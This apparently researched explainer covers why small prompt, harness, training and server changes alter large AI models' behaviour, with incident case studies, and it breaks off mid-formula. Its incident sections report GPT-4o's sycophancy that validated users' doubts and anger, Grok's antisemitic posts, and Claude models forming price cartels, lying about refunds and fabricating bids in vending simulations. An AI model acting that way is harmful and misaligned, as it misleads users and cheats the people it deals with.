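# Why developers cannot always predict what small changes do to large AI models

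## What makes a large AI model a black box?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it produces an answer one fragment at a time. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude combine such models with other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside it (often billions of them) that training has set. Engineers call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. The term fits large AI models imperfectly, because their developers have every weight and can record every intermediate number the model computes. Even so, they often cannot predict how a change will affect the model's behaviour before they try it.

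Developers consider some of these changes small, such as a line of instructions, a server setting, or a modest set of training examples. Occasionally, a small change has a side effect, meaning that it changes behaviour the developer did not mean to alter. Understanding how this can happen requires a rough picture of how the program works.

### From text to an answer

The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and swaps each token for a long row of numbers. The rows then pass through a stack of layers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which each layer adds something to a row instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, set out the arithmetic. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer that receives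 the rows h does two things:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions in the text, so that the row for "it" can include information about the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each row separately. The numbers computed during these steps are the model's activations. They vary with the input, while the weights in Attn and MLP stay the same.

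After the last layer, the model computes a score z for every token on the list and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting the developer picks. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the top-scoring token; a higher temperature makes other tokens more likely. The software draws a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process on the longer text, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. No line of code in this loop deals with refund policies, Portuguese grammar, or when to refuse a request.

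### How training sets the weights

All of that has to come from the weights, which start out random. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous body of text, and an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually follows. The size of the mismatch is the loss, L. For each weight w, the algorithm works out which direction of change would lower the loss and takes a small step that way:

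w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η, the learning rate, fixes the size of the step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the length of pretraining at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. What comes out is good at continuing text and not yet much of an assistant.

Post-training makes a large AI model a black box. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen, usually smaller, dataset, such as a set of well-written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward signal scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Both methods ordinarily adjust the same weights that pretraining set, rather than storing the new behavior in a separate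 part of the model.

Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." The developer chooses the data, the reward and the learning rate, and the training algorithm finds the weights.

### Access without understanding

It is hard to understand a model by reading its weights afterwards, partly because a single weight means nothing by itself. For example, a neuron (one unit of a network) may add up its weighted inputs, pass on a positive total, and turn a negative total into zero. If all its incoming weights are doubled and all its outgoing weights are halved, the network computes exactly what it did before. The meaning lies in how the weights combine, and there are a great many combinations.

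Activations are easier to connect with behaviour, but they are also difficult to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe neurons that respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection, so labelling neurons one by one can mislead. They also point out that two models can produce the same outputs through quite different internal computations. Researchers have made progress on these problems, but *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the existing explanations as partial and limited to processes simpler than a model's high-level abilities.

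In November 2026, several researchers tried the more direct approach of giving a powerful language model a network's raw weights and asking what the network does. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network. Without tools, Astra identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. This is less surprising than it sounds because the inputs came with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and each was tied to a square of the game's grid, as Goedecke (2026) observed in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Three lines of code turn those weights into a heatmap from which a person could guess most of the games. According to *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier's (2026) review of the experiments, Astra failed all four attempts at a harder task, telling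 from the weights alone which of two language models was prone to flattering its users.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image-sorting networks, around 125,000 numbers each, as plain text with the helpful labels removed. Claude's arithmetic was good, and it correctly inferred from statistics stored in one network that training had stopped after about three steps. It was much worse at working out what the networks were for. One network sorted satellite photographs into trees, roads, water and other kinds of land with 99.57% accuracy. Claude took it for a classifier of animal photographs and gave the name "frog" to an output favoured by a feature (a pattern in the activations) that responds most to trees. These were mostly single runs with one model, so they don't show the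 limits of what reading weights might achieve. But Claude misidentified the satellite network even with all its weights, and that network was far smaller than a large language model.

Secrecy and complexity are separate reasons a model can be hard to understand, though people often confuse them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) uses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models too complex for anyone to follow and models whose owners keep them private. A program that courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending is private, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex. The makers of advanced AI systems also keep a lot private, including much about their training data and tests, and publishing it would remove that barrier. Readers who struggle with the formulas above face a different barrier, which they could overcome by studying mathematics.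 Neither publication nor study would help the developer's own engineers, who already have the files and the training.

A large AI model is opaque even to its developers, in two ways. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish not knowing what patterns a finished network encodes from not knowing how training produced the network. They attribute the second problem to training's sensitivity to the random starting weights and the data, and to the way each update affects the next. Rewording a prompt involves only the first problem, but changing the training data involves both.

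### Explaining and predicting

"Understanding" a model can mean being able to predict its outputs or being able to explain how it produces them. The satellite network also shows that people can predict a model's outputs without being able to explain them. It correctly labelled 99.57% of test images that were not used in its training. Anyone can therefore predict, at odds of better than 200 to 1, that it will label the next image of the same kind correctly, even with no idea how it does so. Such prediction is often good enough. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* describes a view on which one can establish that a black box is reliable without understanding its inner workings.

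Stein and Raidl illustrate the reverse case with a ball resting on the ridge of a gable roof. Once the ball has rolled down the left side, a physicist can explain that it sat slightly to the left and gravity pulled it down that side. But the offset may be too small to measure, and then nobody can predict which way the ball will roll.

Developers of large models rely heavily on past behavior to predict future behavior. They run a model on thousands of test questions and expect similar results in use. But the results only cover inputs like those in the test and the version of the model that was tested. Barez and colleagues note both limits. Two models may have the same scores even though one relies on a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions, and when a model's weights change after testing, the results describe an earlier version. Even a small change therefore produces, strictly speaking,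 a new system with no test results of its own. The old results usually remain a fair guide, but to know in advance when they won't, the developer would need an explanation of how the model works, which is mostly still missing.

### Senses of "emergent"

Researchers often call these surprises emergent, a term commonly used loosely in AI for behaviour that nobody specified and that was not evident from the parts or from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of definitions, traces the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that one cannot understand large aggregates of particles by extrapolating from the properties of a few.

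Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word "emergence" for a stricter meaning. On their account, a system has emergent properties when a new, coarser description of it becomes available that leaves out the fine detail and still predicts what happens. Their model case is fluid dynamics, which lets an engineer work out how water flows through a pipe without tracking molecules. Emergence in this sense doesn't require suddenness or surprise. It makes a system easier for developers to predict, whereas people using the word loosely are often describing something they failed to predict.

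The loose sense itself covers at least three situations, and each calls for a different comparison.

The most familiar kind of unpredictability concerns abilities that appear as models get larger. Krakauer and colleagues cite a test of three-digit addition that compared models of different sizes. A model with six billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Researchers dispute whether such jumps are real or partly a product of the scoring.

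Traits can also result from narrow training rather than from a model's size. Developers can compare a model before and after fine-tuning it on a limited task and find that its behaviour has changed on other tasks. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves harmfully in many contexts after being trained on a narrow task.

Other behavior appears only when a model runs in a harness, the software that manages its prompts, memory, tools and settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes OpenAI's GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Suppose a harness runs the code that a model writes and sends back any error message with an instruction to try again. The model may then keep working around an obstacle for hours, although without the harness the same model, with the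 same weights, would have produced one answer and stopped.

### Where a small change can enter

Developers can therefore alter a system's behaviour in several ways, only some of which involve training. The table lists them, from changing the machines that run the model to changing the reward used to train it. The system prompt, in the third row, is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's text.

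| Layer | An example of a small change | What it alters directly |
|---|---|---|
| Serving hardware and numerical precision | Storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 | The rounding of weights and sums |
| Sampling | Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | The odds of drawing each token |
| Prompt | Adding a sentence to the system prompt | The input, and with it the activations |
| Harness | Dropping old messages from a long conversation | What the model receives in each round |
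| Training data | Adding a few thousand examples | The weights |
| Reward | Adding a bonus for short answers | Which outputs training favours, and so the weights |

A small change to a transformer can have a large effect because a transformer is not linear. In a linear function, f(cx) = c·f(x), so a change a tenth as large has a tenth of the effect. In a transformer, a change that fades in one layer may grow in the next. Choosing tokens can also turn a tiny difference in scores into a different output. Suppose the two leading tokens score 5.00 and 4.99 and the software always takes the higher. A shift of 0.02 in one score, which a rounding difference can easily cause, can reverse the choice, and the model then generates every later token from a different text.

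Changes to data or reward affect a model through training updates. Each update adjusts the weights that affect the loss on the new examples, but the model also uses those weights for other tasks. Unless developers add a term for those tasks, the update formula does not account for the effect on them.

Measurements on real networks show that the size of a change can be a poor guide to its effect. To fit a network's weights into a prompt, Ahmed rounded them to three decimal places. This changed almost every number in the network, but test accuracy moved by at most 0.33 percentage points. In the satellite data, accuracy rose from 35.6% after the third training update to 76.6% after the fourth.

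Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, to make it better at mathematics. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, although the edit taught it no mathematics. Maier explains that Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its output limit, and that the edit weakened the pattern of activations behind this repetition. Repetition spoils other kinds of answers too, so the model's score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0% to 62.3%, although the researchers had asked only for better mathematics.

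That side effect was welcome, but others are not. In *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this kind of editing, language models were still not precise enough to patch faults in a network without "catastrophic collateral damage".

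## What has gone wrong when developers made small changes?

Small changes have caused side effects in products that millions of people use, and the developers have sometimes published explanations. Five such incidents, from April 2025 to May 2026, involved OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. In two of them the developer changed only the software or instructions around the model, and in the other three it changed the model's training. Most of the figures about these incidents come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can rarely check them.

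### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programmers, in which a Claude model edits code and runs other software. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how much text the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company thought the trade-off was worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic added notices reminding them that they could raise the setting, but most people left it at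 medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

The next change, on 26 March, affected sessions that users had left idle. Normally the harness sends the model its own earlier reasoning with each new message, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers cache a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper, and discard it after a period of inactivity. Since the servers would have to reprocess the conversation anyway, Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, and then carry on as normal.

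Once a session had been idle for an hour, a bug made the harness drop Claude's earlier reasoning again at every later turn, leaving the model with only its latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the harness dropped even the reasoning behind the current job. Users found that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. Their usage allowances also ran down faster, probably because the shortened requests no longer matched the cached copy.

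The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers trying to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find the cause, which they fixed on 10 April. Users had even less information, so it was hard for them to tell a harmful change from a cosmetic one. In reply to one user's detailed analysis, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, explained that a new setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not affect the reasoning itself.

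The last change shipped on 16 April with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (its requests to other software) and to 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran more ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

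A 3% drop on one evaluation is modest. Anthropic also attributes the damage to the line combined with other prompt changes, so the figure is a poor measure of how much worse Claude Code became for a typical user. The three changes reached different users at different times, and from 26 March to 7 April some users could have had two at once. The complaints looked to Anthropic like a broad, patchy decline. At first the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its tests reproduced the problems.

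Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that the public gets. It will also run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continue the ablations. Any change that might trade away intelligence will go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

### Grok's sixteen hours

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted praise of Adolf Hitler, stereotypes about Jews, and insinuations about the surname "Steinberg", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI stopped the public replies that evening. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reported that private chats with Grok kept working and that the public account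 returned that Saturday with an explanation.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that sits between X and the model. The update accidentally added obsolete instructions to the model's input for 16 hours. xAI's engineers ran ablations on the instructions and blamed three lines that told Grok to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to write engaging replies that sounded human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever was in the thread, including hate speech.

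The press had already suspected a different change. On the evening of Sunday 6 July, a day before the faulty update, xAI edited Grok's published system prompt. The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* that xAI had added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated. NPR linked the posts to this edit. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday 8 July, the day of the worst posts, but did not include it among the three lines it blamed.

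The timing fits both explanations. xAI has the better evidence because its engineers could test the effect of removing one line at a time. However, its statement gives no figures for those tests, and outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Grok's general distrust of mainstream sources, at least, was not new. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* notes that the prompt xAI had published on 16 May, seven weeks earlier, already described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and discouraged blind deference to the mainstream.

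xAI insists that the model was not at fault. In a letter to members of Congress, which Jewish Insider obtained, its head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and wrote that the company had changed no model parameters, training data or fine-tuning. That may be true of the change and still leave out part of the cause. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jewish surnames, so that material must have come from what the model had learned and from the posts it was answering. PBS pointed to Grok's training material as well as its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models learn from unfiltered online text and that the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce the toxic part of it. Musk himself, in a post of 12 July that Maginative quotes, described spending several hours on the system prompt without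 solving the problem, and complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

xAI deleted the obsolete instructions, restructured the system around the bot and undertook to publish its new system prompt. According to the letter, it also added more tests before release.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had given five major updates in less than a year. For each update, developers tested many minor adjustments to post-training separately, combined them into a single model, and evaluated the result. The update released on 24 and 25 April was meant to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective" (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), but the updated model was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts,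 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Other changes were meant to make better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

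Some invented numbers show how two harmless adjustments can add up to a harmful one. Suppose that training combines two scores, giving the main one a weight of w:

R = w · r(main) + (1 − w) · r(thumbs)

An honest answer earns 0.8 on the main score and 0.4 from users' thumbs. A flattering answer earns 0.6 and 0.9.

| Adjustments made | w | R, honest answer | R, flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
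| None | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Either one alone | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

When developers test each adjustment alone, the honest answer scores higher both times. With both adjustments in place, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards flattery, however small the margin. OpenAI's real reward has many more parts, and the company does not report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal to measure that signal's effect. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. In its first account, a few days earlier, it had blamed a focus on short-term feedback.

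OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The update did well on its standard evaluations, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well, but this was weak evidence because a sycophantic model tells users what they like to hear. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were thinking more of its tone and style than of flattery. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, considered this decision the biggest mistake in the affair.

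OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By Sunday 27 April, users' reactions had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems with personality or honesty, even when the measurements look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early.

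### Goblins in GPT-5

Another of OpenAI's rewards had a sillier side effect that lasted far longer. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI examined its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase caused little alarm at the time, but mentions of the creatures multiplied with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and staff looked again.

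Most of them came from one setting. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one named "Nerdy" had a system prompt that called for playful language and a passion for knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, then, goblins were about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The prompt invited whimsy, which explained part of this, but training explained more. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, without knowing that it also tended to favor outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Staff later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores on the whole to the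 outputs with those words.

But goblins also appeared in responses to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 10 to 50 per thousand responses, the rate without it might have risen from 0.1 to 0.5. Nerdy could therefore produce most of the goblins even as they became more common in other conversations.

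OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. The reward favoured playful answers, some of which mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often during training. Developers reused some of its outputs as fine-tuning examples, and the next version learned the habit from them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Staff also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

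In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention them.

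The goblins in GPT-5.5 are good evidence that the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. They are weaker evidence for the loop, because OpenAI's account does not compare a model trained on the goblin-filled examples with an otherwise identical model trained without them. Controlled experiments on narrow training include such comparisons.

### Business lessons for Claude

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on holding its own against hostile AI agents. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, puts such skills to use. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating with them by email, stocking the machine and setting prices. Its score is the final bank balance. Opus 4.7 did very well, but some of its methods were unethical. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that recent Claude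 models, including Opus 4.7, had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their hold over a competitor's supplies to dictate its prices.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that the business training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic found this by investigating how different parts of training affect a model's conduct, and it left the business training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs then found none of the earlier deception or power-seeking in the new model. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often, and it made much less money.

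| Final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | Max effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, with the business training | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without it | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the loss to Opus 4.8 bargaining less well and being easier to scam, and Andon Labs gives details of both. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, in one run paying more than $9,000 for a "membership".

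The balance fell by 73% at Max effort and by 27% at High, but the larger figure probably overstates the effect of removing the training. At Max, Opus 4.8 produced about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7. It therefore more often reached the limit on how much text it could process at once, and each time the system had to condense its history. Andon Labs suspects that it lost information as a result. Even the comparison at High effort does not isolate the effect of removing the training, because the two models also differed in other ways.

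The benefit is just as hard to isolate. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* partly credits the missing training for the model's honesty in general, including its pointing out the flaws in 96.3% of flawed coding sessions it was asked to summarise. Anthropic draws the connection when discussing the vending simulation, and extending it to code is a guess. The training given to Opus 4.7 also cannot be the only source of the dishonest tactics, since the earlier Opus 4.6 had used them too.

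Some of the tactics soon came back. In June, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote. In other business simulations it formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers. Anthropic had written in May that it was working on training that would improve business skills and keep the model honest, but judging by these results, it had not yet found a way to do both.

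### The incidents compared

The table treats the three changes to Claude Code separately, because they had different causes and ended on different dates.

| Change | Intended effect | What happened | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: lower default effort | Shorter waits | Worse results than users would accept | Complaints from users | 34 days |
| Claude Code: clearing old reasoning | Cheaper, faster return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness and repetition | Complaints, then more than a week of debugging | 15 days |
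| Claude Code: word limits in the prompt | Shorter answers | A 3% drop on one evaluation | Ablations with broader evaluations | 4 days |
| Grok: obsolete instructions | None, as xAI switched them on by accident | Antisemitic posts | The posts themselves | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o: thumbs reward and other adjustments | A better default personality | Sycophancy | Users' reactions after release | About 5 days |
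| GPT-5.1 and later: reward for the Nerdy style | Playfulness in one personality | Goblins in all of them | Complaints from users and staff | At least 5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7: business training | Commercial skill, resistance to hostile agents | Dishonesty | Anthropic's study of its training | 6 weeks, until the next model |

How long a side effect lasted depended partly on whether its cause was in the prompt or in the model's weights. xAI and Anthropic could delete the responsible lines from a prompt as soon as they identified them. OpenAI removed the sycophancy almost as fast, because it could go back to the previous weights of GPT-4o, which had most of the same abilities. It could not remove the mentions of goblins as easily, because they had built up over several models and had entered the data for the next one. Anthropic's remedy for the dishonesty reached users only with a new model.

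### How far opacity explains them

The caching fault was in ordinary software, so the developer would not have avoided it even if the model had been as readable as ordinary software. Code that should have run once ran at every turn, and anyone who noticed this could have predicted that the model would be forgetful without knowing anything about its weights. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Willison (2026) concluded that the models did not cause any of Claude Code's problems. The model's opacity may still have slowed the diagnosis, because a language model's answers vary anyway and a few bad ones are weak evidence of a fault.

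The effort setting is an even clearer case. Anthropic knew that more reasoning generally gives better answers, and it had measured the loss in quality at medium effort before making the change. It misjudged how much its users would mind, which it could not have learned from the model even if the model had been perfectly transparent.

The effect of the word limits was harder to predict, though not a complete surprise either. Anthropic believed that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it smarter on hard problems, and a model that writes less between steps has less text to build on. A careful engineer might therefore have guessed that the limits would do some harm. But nobody could have worked out how much harm, or on which tasks, by reading the one-line instruction or the model's several billion weights. Anthropic had to measure the harm, and its measurements missed it for weeks, partly for statistical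 reasons.

Grok's outburst involved both an ordinary software fault and instructions whose effects were hard to predict. Conventional code switched on the wrong instructions, and standard checks could have stopped it. Someone reading those instructions beforehand would probably have worried about the line on offending people. But the lines about matching a post's tone and sounding human look like routine advice for a chatbot, and xAI did not learn that they mattered until it removed them afterwards. Musk spent hours on the system prompt, which suggests that the people in charge of Grok could not easily work out which words would produce the behaviour they wanted.

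OpenAI could have foreseen, without looking inside the model, that its changes would push GPT-4o toward sycophancy. People tend to like agreement, and the company had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o. Because the model is opaque, OpenAI could not work out when several adjustments, each acceptable alone, would together make it too sycophantic. But a test for sycophancy would probably have revealed the problem before release, and listening more to the testers who felt that something was wrong might have too. Most of the remedies OpenAI listed concern tests and decisions.

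The goblin habit is the strongest evidence that models are opaque. Rewarding a playful, bookish manner gives no reason to expect goblins in particular, and OpenAI did not know that its reward favoured them until it compared the scores of thousands of outputs. Even someone who had known that could not have told from the reward how far the habit would spread beyond the one personality the reward was meant for. The habit was also harmless in any single answer, so tests had no obvious failure to catch.

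The general risk of the business training is easy to see in hindsight, because teaching a model to drive a hard bargain may well teach it to bluff. The model's opacity mattered more when Anthropic tried to repair the damage. Anthropic could identify the training responsible, but it could not edit the weights to remove the lying and keep the resistance to scams. It had to either keep all of the training or drop it, and when it dropped the training, Opus 4.8 became easier to cheat.

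## Why can server settings alter a model's answers?

A model can give different answers on different machines even when its weights and the prompt stay the same. Some variation is deliberate, since the software usually draws tokens at random. But answers also vary at temperature 0, when the software always takes the most probable token and the same prompt should give the same text. This happens because computers round numbers, and the effect of the rounding depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is.

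### How rounding changes a word

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits. Many developers run models in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number that can be stored after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the gap after 1 is 65,536 times smaller. When a sum falls between two numbers the format can store, the computer rounds it to the nearer one.

As a result, the order of addition can change the total. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16:

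(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 ≈ 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up. In the second line, the computer adds each one to 1 separately. Each is less than half a step, so it is rounded away. In FP32, both orders give about 1.0043.

A model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, so a different order can shift its final scores slightly. That makes no difference when one token is far ahead. Yuan and colleagues show what can happen when two tokens are close, using two answers that one model gave to the same question:

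| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in another run |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The software chose "know" in one run and "have" in the other, where "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point. From then on, the model was continuing a different text in each run.

Rounding could plausibly produce a shift of this size. At a temperature of 1, the gap between the two scores in the "know" run was ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the scores lay in that range, rounding one of them to the neighbouring number would have closed the gap.

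Confident predictions are much safer. A small change Δz in a token's score changes its probability p by roughly

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz

A Δz of 0.125 changes a token's probability p by about 3 percentage points when p is 50%, but by only 0.1 points when p is 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this pattern in measurements on several types of GPU, the chips that run most models. Variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 20% and 80%, and negligible near 0 or 100%. Long answers also varied more than short ones, because they contain more tokens that could change.

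### Why the order of addition changes

Yuan and colleagues blame the many cores of a GPU, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab disagreed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), reporting that a GPU multiplied the same two grids of numbers 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. The usual software for running a language model does not add numbers in whatever order the cores finish.

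The order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. When a batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When a batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, so their requests can change the order of addition even though their text does not enter anyone else's answer.

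To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Later differences produced the rest of the 80 versions.

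### What this does to test scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences could change a model's test scores. They ran four models at temperature 0 in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 and MATH500 are sets of competition mathematics problems. The two DeepSeek models are reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

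| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 looks alarming, but AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.33 points. Suppose that a model solves problem i with probability pᵢ, and that its luck on one problem does not affect the next. The standard deviation of its accuracy on n problems is then

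√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

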